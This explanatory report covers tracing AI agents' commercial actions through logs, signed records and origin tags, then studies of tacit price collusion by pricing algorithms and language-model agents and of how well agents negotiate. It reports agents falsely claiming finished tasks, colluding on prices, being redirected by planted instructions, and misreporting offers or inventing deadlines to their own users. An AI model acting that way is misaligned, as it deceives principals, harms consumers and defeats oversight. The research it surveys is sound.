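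Current software often lacks the basic information needed to trace an agent's actions to its owner. Researchers from universities, civil society and industry studied the four most widely used agent frameworks, the toolkits with which developers build agents. They found no identifiers that stayed with an agent over time and no record of which people had approved which tasks. An October 2026 opinion article in *MIT Technology Review* described the results, as summarised in Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026). The article compares this to a bank with a thousand new employees whose badges change every day. Reid and colleagues also list standards for agent identity among the gaps in today's infrastructure.

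An identifier shows which key signed a message, but not whether the agent stayed within its authority or whether someone had stolen the key. Intruders also have no reason to register their agents. A marketplace can turn away agents without a certificate, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used real credentials that belonged to other people.

Agents can also start sub-agents to do part of a task. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. If all the sub-agents sign with the same key, supplier B can tell that the buyer is responsible but not which sub-agent made a mistake.

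### Activity logs

Activity logs record certain inputs and outputs so that people can reconstruct events afterwards. Chan and colleagues would have both deployers and tool providers keep them. Their usefulness depends on how much detail they record. Nian and colleagues distinguish between noting that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. An entry in the buyer's log that reads "Quote received" shows only that an action happened, and nobody could use it to trace the power cut unless it also included the 80-watt figure.

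The steps before an action matter too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or found a way around them. A gap in the log may mean that a step didn't happen or that nobody recorded it. Logging the start and end of each stage could help auditors tell which.

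Proposals differ on whether to log an agent's reasoning. The *MIT Technology Review* article proposes one kind of log for events, including human decisions and changes to an agent's permissions or memory, and another for the agent's reasoning and its confidence in its actions. If an agent recommends refusing a mortgage and an adviser agrees, the bank or its regulator should be able to reconstruct both decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave reasoning out. They argue that it varies between models, that it may expose private or proprietary information, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

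Investigators do not need an agent's reasoning text to establish which agent acted or for whom. The text is more useful for finding the cause, although it may be incomplete or misleading. A firm could store it privately and release it only in a serious investigation.

Cost also limits how much firms can log. Srikumar and Nguyen advise firms to log high-stakes work in more detail instead of saving every step, and note that cybersecurity teams often record only a sample of network traffic. Sampling works badly across firms that do not coordinate. If the four firms in the power cut each kept a random tenth of their ordinary events, the chance that all four had kept the relevant entry would be 1 in 10,000. They could avoid this by using a shared reference to choose which deals to keep, so that all four kept the same ones.

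Some platforms do not keep logs for long. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offers only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history. The hosting company's power cut came more than four days after the manufacturer's mistake, and by then a short window could have dropped any entries from the time of the mistake.

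A complete log can also be wrong. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents in a live laboratory. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task, but the state of the system did not match their reports, according to Constellation Research's *Agents of Chaos paper raises agentic AI questions* (2026). Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore record separately what the model proposed, what command ran and what changed as a result.

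### Tags that show where data came from

In the power cut, an investigator would want to trace the 80-watt figure itself. An origin tag allows this because it travels with a piece of data and identifies its source. The tag can include a hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the tag identifies the exact version that an agent read.

The manufacturer's agent would publish its catalogue entry with hashes of that entry and of the original specification sheet. Supplier B's agent would attach both hashes to the power figure in its quote, and the buyer's agent would pass them on to the hosting company. After the power cut, an investigator could use the hashes to trace the figure back to the two documents, compare them and find that the manufacturer's agent had dropped the zero before supplier B's agent received the figure.

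Bindschaedler and colleagues include in each log entry hashes of the documents an agent retrieved and of its software versions. The document hashes also help trace planted instructions. If agents at several firms began to behave oddly, investigators could check whether the agents had all read the same document, even if none had repeated its wording.

But a tag shows only that an agent had access to a document, which may not have influenced what the agent did next. The buyer's agent might have chosen supplier B for its price, regardless of the servers' power use. Nian and colleagues similarly note that ordinary traces record what each step did but not what it relied on.

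One way to test the cause is to rerun the same version of the agent without the suspect document. Because an agent's output varies, a single run would prove little. Suppose the buyer's agent chose supplier B in 90 of 100 runs with the 80-watt figure and in 30 of 100 with the correct one. The error probably mattered, but nobody could be certain that it decided the original purchase, since the agent sometimes chose B with the correct figure. The test would require the buyer's private instructions, the rival offers and a copy of the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

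Tags are also easy to lose. If supplier B's agent copied the number without the tag, or an employee typed it into a spreadsheet, the trail would end there.

### Records that each firm signs

Supplier B could later alter its log to show that it had quoted 800 watts. To prevent this, each firm can sign its part of the record when making the entry.

1. Supplier B's agent writes a log entry for the quote, signs it and sends it to the buyer.
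2. The buyer's agent checks the signature.
3. It writes its own entry, which includes a hash of B's entry, and signs that.
4. It sends the signed entry back to B as a receipt.
5. When the buyer's agent books space with the hosting company, the two firms repeat the procedure and include a hash of the previous entry.

Anyone with the entries can then follow the hashes from the hosting company back to supplier B. The hashes also solve the problem with the clocks, because the buyer's entry contains a hash of B's quote, so the buyer's agent must have written it after B's entry, whatever time the log gives. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the same kind of link to connect a delegated task to the request that started it.

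A signature proves who vouched for a record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. Supplier B's quote of 80 watts would carry a valid signature, and so would an agent's false report that it had finished a job. The buyer's receipt would confirm that B had sent the figure, but the buyer had no independent knowledge of how much power the servers used. Two firms that wanted to hide something could also sign a false account together.

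Signatures are still useful in a dispute, because Supplier B could not deny having sent the figure and the buyer could not claim to have received a different one. The two firms could then argue about who should have checked it.

### Shared logs that reveal tampering

A firm that signs each log entry separately can still leave some out later. Nian and colleagues rank log protection from none, through logs that only allow additions and logs whose entries are linked by hashes, to signed logs that outsiders can verify. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

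In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. To hide the change, the firm would have to rewrite every later entry.

It could do so if nobody else had a copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have firms publish a small fingerprint of their logs at regular intervals. The software computes a hash for each entry in a batch, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, M(t), remains. It then joins this to the previous fingerprint and hashes the two together:

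R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

R(t) is the new fingerprint, and ‖ means the software joins the two strings end to end. Since each fingerprint depends on the previous one, the firm cannot remove a whole batch without leaving a visible break. It also cannot show the buyer and a regulator different versions of its log, because only one will match the published fingerprint.

The firm does not have to publish the entries themselves. To prove that a quote was in a batch of 100 entries, supplier B would disclose the quote's entry and seven hashes, and could keep the other 99 private.

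Suppose B publishes a fingerprint every hour, and an intruder takes over its computers at 14:20. The intruder could rewrite entries made since 14:00, but changes to anything earlier would conflict with the published fingerprints. Publishing more often shortens the period whose entries an intruder could rewrite.

Firms that already trust a common third party can have it store or timestamp the fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls, only when the firms have not already agreed on one. In their tests, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, and publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. The system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to present conflicting versions. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of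 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checked each action before allowing it.

This overhead is small for a purchase that takes several days, so getting firms to agree on a system is probably the harder task. The tests mostly used simulated work and did not involve rival firms with something to hide.

Such a log can reveal changes to its entries, but it cannot show that the firm recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Supplier B's agent could make a private agreement through a channel that the recorder does not cover, and the log would still pass every check. The system also cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken control. The published fingerprint is useless to an investigator if the firm loses or withholds the entry behind it, so the firms need a separate agreement on storing the entries and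 providing access to them.

### The privacy objection

A lasting identifier makes it easier to trace an agent, and also to track the person who uses it. If a woman's shopping agent used the same identifier to buy books, medicine and train tickets, sellers could combine their records into a detailed profile of her, and a single delivery address would reveal who she was. Chan and colleagues examined how their measures could reduce privacy and concentrate power, and called for more study before anyone adopted them. The privacy concern is weaker for the buyer in the server purchase, since companies usually trade under registered names.

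Pseudonyms that an authority can trace to their owners offer a partial answer. Car number plates work similarly. Anyone can write down a plate, but only certain people can look up the owner. An issuer would verify a buyer's identity once and give her agent a different pseudonym for each seller. The sellers could check that the issuer had verified someone without learning who it was. The issuer would reveal her name only in circumstances defined in advance, such as a court order in a fraud case. To limit the issuer's power, the system could require a second organisation to approve each disclosure.

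Using a different pseudonym with each firm, however, makes it harder for investigators to link records. If the buyer's agent had one name with supplier B and another with the hosting company, nobody could match their logs by name until the issuer revealed who was behind both pseudonyms. A reference number for each deal would reduce this problem. All four firms would attach the same number to their records of the server purchase, and the next purchase would get a new one. An investigator could then trace the faulty figure without being able to trace the buyer's other purchases. Delivery addresses and payment details might still identify an individual.

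Firms can also limit how much of a log an investigator sees. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each event has its own encryption key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. But if a court forces the firm to hand over the key for a whole batch, the court can read every event in it.

Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared log format to include privacy rules from the start, covering what firms record, who may see it and how long they keep it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns against responding to every failure with more logging, which can gather more data about workers and users than a dispute requires. Extra logging may not help the people affected, either. Even if all four firms kept perfect logs of the power cut, the website's owner could do little with them unless she could obtain them, understand them and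 take them to someone who can order a remedy.

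## What prices reveal about coordination between agents

Regulators and customers who cannot obtain a firm's logs can often still see its prices. If several sellers' agents keep prices high by responding to one another, this might be visible in the prices, but ordinary events can produce the same prices.

Suppose suppliers A and B publish weekly prices for the same memory module, and an outsider collects them.

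| Week | A's price | B's price | A's margin if costs rose | A's margin if costs stayed at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $106 | $100 | $10 | $16 |
| 4 | $106 | $106 | $10 | $16 |
| 5 | $112 | $106 | $10 | $22 |
| 6 | $112 | $112 | $10 | $22 |

Perhaps the manufacturer raised its price by $6 in week 3 and again in week 5, and B passed on each increase a week after A because its supply contract renews a week later. Or perhaps costs never changed, and A's agent tried a higher price, B's agent matched it instead of taking A's customers, and A's agent then tried again.

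An outsider sees the same data in both cases. Cost data would distinguish them, because A's margin stays at $10 in one and more than doubles in the other. For some goods, an outsider can estimate costs from public figures, such as the price of crude oil, but what A pays the manufacturer is private. Even a wider margin would rule out only the shared cost increase. It wouldn't prove coordination, because strong demand or a third supplier leaving the market could also have widened it.

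### When it pays to keep a price high

If A and B never agreed on the higher prices, economists call the coordinated version tacit collusion. The firms keep prices above the competitive level just by responding to each other. At the competitive level, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. In week 4, B could have stayed at $100 and kept taking A's customers, but whether that would have been profitable depends on what A would have done next.

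Economists study this choice as a pricing game that the same firms play over and over. Four quantities matter:

- π_H is each firm's profit per period while both charge the high price.
- π_U is a firm's profit in the one period when it undercuts its rival.
- π_N is each firm's profit per period at the competitive price, to which both firms drop after the undercutting.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of $1 of profit that arrives one period later. It lies between 0 and 1.

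A firm prefers the high price if

π_H / (1 − δ) ≥ π_U + δπ_N / (1 − δ)

The left side is the present value of earning π_H for ever. The right side is one period of undercutting followed by competitive profits for ever. Rearranging gives the lowest discount factor at which the high price can last:

δ ≥ (π_U − π_H) / (π_U − π_N)

Suppose each supplier earns $10,000 a week at the high price, $16,000 in a week of undercutting and $6,000 a week at the competitive price. The threshold discount factor is (16 − 10) / (16 − 6) = 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $100,000, while undercutting is worth $70,000, made up of $16,000 in the first week and $54,000 from later weeks at the competitive price. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping the price high is worth $20,000 and undercutting is worth $22,000, so the supplier undercuts.

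A "period" here is the time a rival takes to react. If a rival's software reacts within an hour, a seller who undercuts it gets only an hour of extra sales, and few sellers value money an hour from now much less than money now. For this reason, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, expect fast pricing software to make undercutting less attractive.

High prices can last under the conditions the formula gives, but so can low prices. To find out which prices software arrives at, researchers have built small markets where pricing programs compete.

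### Learning algorithms that answered price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time goes on. After each choice, it updates the table with the profit it made.

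In the main experiment, two such programs sold similar products and chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It knew nothing about demand at the start and could not send messages. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the result as a profit gain:

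Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm after the programs' behaviour settled, and π_M is the profit per firm if a single owner set both prices. The gain is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

With two firms, the gain was between 70% and 90% across settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

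Calvano and colleagues did not take high prices alone as proof that the programs were colluding. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, programs also restricted output and so raised prices, even though they had no memory of past prices and could not have punished a rival for undercutting. Those programs had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

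They also varied the discount factor, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The threshold for their market was about 0.40. At 0.35, below the threshold, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices.

Outsiders cannot force a real firm to cut its price, so they have to wait for a cut and watch how rivals react. A matching cut is not enough to show coordination, because competing firms match each other's cuts too. The experiment showed a more distinctive pattern, in which both programs responded to a small cut by setting still lower prices before returning to the old one. Calvano and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain as prices drifting back to a stable level but makes sense as punishment. Finding such a pattern in real data would take many price cuts and a market in which little else was changing.

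These programs learned slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models in the same market

Agents built on language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received its production cost, up to 100 periods of both firms' prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The researchers instructed each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation, or that its rival was also software.

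The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, using OpenAI's GPT-4. One version repeated the goal of profit and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher with the version that repeated the profit goal, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

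Fish and colleagues repeated that version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier. The table adds Calvano and colleagues' profit gain, calculated from the average profits. The production cost is 1.

| Case | Average price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
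| GPT-5.2, told twice to seek profit | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

The GPT-5.2 agents charged more than the GPT-4 agents in the table but earned less. A few runs with extreme prices may explain this, since the median GPT-5.2 run had a lower price (1.72) and a higher profit (29.19).

According to the formula, a seller that cares less about future profits should be more willing to undercut. Fish and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 agents that profit now is always better than profit later. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. An owner who adds such an instruction to make an agent compete harder may therefore not succeed.

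The agents' notes contained only a little evidence of what was happening. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reran early periods with an agent's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. A firm has little reason to set its monitor to flag sentences about avoiding price wars, since high prices raise its profits.

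Fish and colleagues also measured the agents' reactions from prices alone. When the instructions repeated the profit goal, a rival's $1 price cut was followed by a cut of about 10 cents in the next period, compared with 2 cents under the other version. An outsider could run the same calculation on public prices. But costs in the experiment never changed. In a real market, a shared cost increase that reached one firm a week before the other, as in the memory-module example, would also make one firm's price appear to follow the other's.

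### Small changes in the market, different prices

Later experiments suggest that high prices depend heavily on the number and type of agents competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents with a long-term outlook settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Three agents took longer to settle, but their markup was 36%. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. When language-model agents competed against Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 periods.

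In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every sale. Most ordinary learning algorithms end up setting prices close to cost there. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period after reading the full history of both firms' prices. In another set-up, the model received a summary of its own past profits and chose probabilities for a range of prices. Software then used those probabilities to draw the actual price for the next 25 periods. Two agents with this set-up moved towards competitive prices.

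In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other stayed just below it and took the sales. Occasionally, the first agent briefly cut its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Both firms' prices could stay above cost throughout. Someone watching only the prices might see the frequent undercutting as healthy competition.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs to examine how a firm sets up its agent, as well as the agent's instructions and underlying model, because the setup also affects prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Their results mean that an outsider who knows every seller uses a language model still knows little about whether prices are too high.

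Coordination also does not have to appear in the price of any one product. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided several product markets between them without communicating. If one firm stopped selling memory and the other stopped selling processors, an outsider could not compare their prices for either product. The paper also cites work in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement between the platform and the sellers.

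Agents in real markets may also be able to communicate through channels other than prices. Fish and colleagues blocked all such channels, but they point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used them to collude. Agents could in principle hide these signals in ordinary-looking messages.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce, partly because firms rarely reveal what pricing software they use or when they adopted it, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. Researchers could get around this by studying German petrol stations, because Germany collects and publishes their prices and self-learning pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

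In the main study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's authors, describe the four signs they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
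- how strongly it reacted to local weather

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the clearest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as expected if the method was detecting the new software.

Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For instance, an owner might buy it because business is already improving. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a given station would. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations, and that decision should depend little on conditions at a single one.

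They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted, while MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gave 30%. A driver would hardly notice either increase, because if a station makes 8 cents a litre, a 40% higher margin adds only 3.2 cents to the price.

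The pattern across markets is stronger evidence of coordination than the average increase. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also raise margins at a station with no nearby competitors, or at one that adopts while its rival doesn't. Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins for stations without competitors. Where every station adopted, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method accounts for part of this, since it counts a faster response to competitors as one of the signs of adoption, but the difference between cuts and rises is harder to explain that way.

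The study could not show why the programs behaved as they did, because the researchers did not know which software any station used. A shared vendor might be coordinating neighbouring stations, or programs from different vendors might have learned to respond to one another. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of pricing software to find out which stations use which products. They say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any of the companies.

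### Are price screens enough?

Competition authorities already use statistical tests called screens to search prices and bids for suspicious patterns. A screen might look for prices that suddenly stop varying, rivals whose prices always move together, or margins that jump without a change in costs. One could reasonably argue that these tests will also work on AI agents, since they don't require knowing what anyone was thinking.

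The petrol study supports this view because it found, without access to the stations' files, that software likely had an effect. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* gives another supporting example, in which a leading retailer raised prices at a handful of stations, waited for competitors to match them, and then continued the increase over several days. Detailed price data can reveal such a sequence.

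An outsider can sometimes recover a simple pricing rule from very little data. Baronchelli recounts how, in 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause from the listings. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's, so the price rose by about 27% with each round (0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27). This was a mistake rather than collusion, and both programs followed fixed formulas, which a language model's pricing need not do.

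Screens work best on goods like petrol, whose prices are public and reported often and whose main cost is easy to follow. (Publishing more prices has a drawback, because it also helps sellers watch one another.) The $18,000 price in the server purchase was a private offer to a single buyer, so an outsider would have no series of prices to test unless the marketplace supplied one.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, and sellers are coordinating in 20 of them. If the screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 18 coordinated markets and 49 others, so only 27% of its alarms would be real. An alarm would therefore be a poor basis for a fine, but the screen would still help the authority decide where to look, because it narrows 1,000 markets to 67.

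Even when an authority correctly detects coordination from prices, the firms may not have broken the law. Competition law in most countries targets agreements, and Clark and Ershov write that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software would not normally break it. An authority that proved tacit collusion from prices alone might therefore have no one to prosecute. For this reason, some economists want the law to prohibit certain pricing rules, such as automatic retaliation against price cuts. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them.

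That test is easier with a program whose rules are in its code. With a language-model agent, the authority would have to guess which competitors the agent will meet, as a firm does when it tests its own agent before release. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong guess could change the prices.

Authorities can find suspicious markets from prices without seeing inside the agents, but they usually need the firms' records to learn what produced those prices.

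### What documents added in the RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords in the United States. Clark and Ershov report that by mid-2023 the company faced more than 20 lawsuits from plaintiffs who said the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The plaintiffs described an arrangement in which competitors all deal with the same company, which coordinates their prices, instead of dealing with each other.

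Rents alone could not show whether landlords were coordinating through the software. Landlords in the same city face the same shortages, interest rates and repair costs, so their rents would often rise together even without it.

The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, after an investigation that produced internal documents and sworn testimony. Their complaint alleged that landlords gave RealPage private lease data and that its software used competitors' data to recommend rents. It quoted a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing against one another, and a landlord who called the use of other customers' data "classic price fixing". Rents alone could not have shown where the software got its data or what its users thought it was for.

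RealPage denied wrongdoing. In October 2025, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total to settle renters' claims. The following month, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage, subject to court approval. It would bar the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, require any private data used to train it to be at least a year old, and have a court-appointed monitor check compliance. RealPage did not admit liability, so the settlement left open whether the software had broken the law.

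The same kind of search might find much less in a case about tacit collusion between agents. RealPage's software pooled competitors' data by design, and people wrote about why. Fish and colleagues' agents were told only to earn money, and when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not. A merchant could have files full of such instructions and assurances while its agent kept prices high. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But the evidence of what the model did would be scattered across the notes of every seller's agent.

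## What people can tell about deals their agents made

In the server purchase, the buyer's manager can read every message her agent exchanged with supplier B. She can check that the agent stayed within its limit, made no false statements and took the cheapest of the three offers. She cannot tell whether a better agent would have paid $16,500 instead of $18,000. That negotiation never happened, so no firm is withholding the answer and better logging would not have captured it. Even knowing B's price floor would tell her only that a lower price was possible, not that another agent would have obtained it.

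The loss from using a weaker agent for one purchase is

P(weak) − P(strong)

where P is the price each agent would have paid. A buyer who sends one agent sees only one of the two prices.

When the price is missing, the tone of the messages is a poor guide to how good a deal was. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions people had written for a competition (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but more often ended without a deal, and warmth was associated with better results, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A manager who sees that her agent was tough may therefore wrongly conclude that it negotiated well.

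### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where the company could see both prices. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

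Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The employees did not know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

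The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
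| Satisfaction with deals, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median item cost $12, so a difference of $2.50 was substantial. Some gaps were much wider. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The Haiku agent had asked for $40 and come down by $5, which would look like an ordinary concession in the messages. The Opus agent had asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent's mistake was opening too low, and its owner could have recognised that only by seeing the other sale.

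Afterwards, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results, still without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. They also rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

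Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is not as strong as the evidence that they were at a disadvantage. The rankings lean towards Opus, but with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to pass the usual statistical test. People may also have ranked a market highly because they got a book they wanted, even at a worse price. On the other hand, an ordinary customer may find a disadvantage harder to notice, because they see only one outcome and these participants could compare four.

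The price findings have limits too. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Both models came from one developer, which has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model gets better deals. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

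### Offers that came too late

The deal a principal misses may also be one with another seller. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer had a list of requirements, and the researchers scored a purchase as

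utility = value × fit − price

An order scored 1 for fit if it met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers had written every menu and price, so they could work out the best available deal for each customer, which no real customer can do.

When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

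Every model also favoured the first proposal, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and usually ignoring the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than most models did, took the first in 60% of contractor purchases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If a customer's agent stopped at the first acceptable offer, the customer would find a suitable purchase in the log but no cheaper offer to compare it with.

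The market was artificial, and its agents could not learn from earlier purchases, but later studies also found order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards options that shopping agents see early. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to overcome the order effect before it measures the model's preferences. In bargaining, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found lower average prices when the buyer's agent made the first offer.

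Manipulation is easier to spot in a log. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about rivals, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the planted instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models. Newer models can still be manipulated. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports on 6,156 shopping trips by nine models, and only Claude Opus never bought an obviously fake deal. A customer who read the listing could probably have recognised the fake.

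### Unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products such as cars and electronics. A weaker model buying from a strong one paid about 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer would have. Weaker sellers lost more, taking in 7% to 14% less.

In these negotiations, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, which a simple check would catch. Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, which is harder to detect. Average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points between budgets, but an owner who had set a generous limit would see only that the price was well within it.

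Buying the most capable model does not remove the uncertainty. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both sides used the same model, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus (the total gain from a deal) with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When top models from different companies met, swapping their roles as buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Qwen's top model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% as a seller against the others. So the deal a different agent would have made depends on whose agent it faces.

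Liang and Xu could judge each result against a theoretical benchmark because they knew both sides' costs and the probabilities of high and low demand. A company in a real negotiation seldom has this information about its counterparty, but it can at least check its own profit. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did.

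Price comparisons miss some faults that people could find in a log. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Having a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. But in 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled or pressured their own users, for instance by reporting a $48 offer as $52 or inventing a deadline. This behaviour was not correlated with payouts. The users saw only their private conversation with the agent, so they could not check its reports against the negotiation.

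### What random assignment adds

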